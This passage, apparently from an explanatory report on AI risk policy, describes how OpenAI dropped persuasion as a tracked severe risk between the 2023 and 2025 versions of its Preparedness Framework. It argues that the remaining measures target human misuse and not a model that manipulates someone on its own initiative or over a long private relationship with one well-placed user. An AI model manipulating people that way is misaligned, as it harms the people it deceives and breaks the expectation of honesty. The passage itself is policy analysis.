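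OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, in Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, from December 2023, it had tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI now leaves persuasion to other measures, such as its rules against using ChatGPT for political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. Those measures address people who misuse the product to reach the public, but they offer little protection against a model that manipulates someone on its own initiative, or against a long private relationship with one well-placed user.
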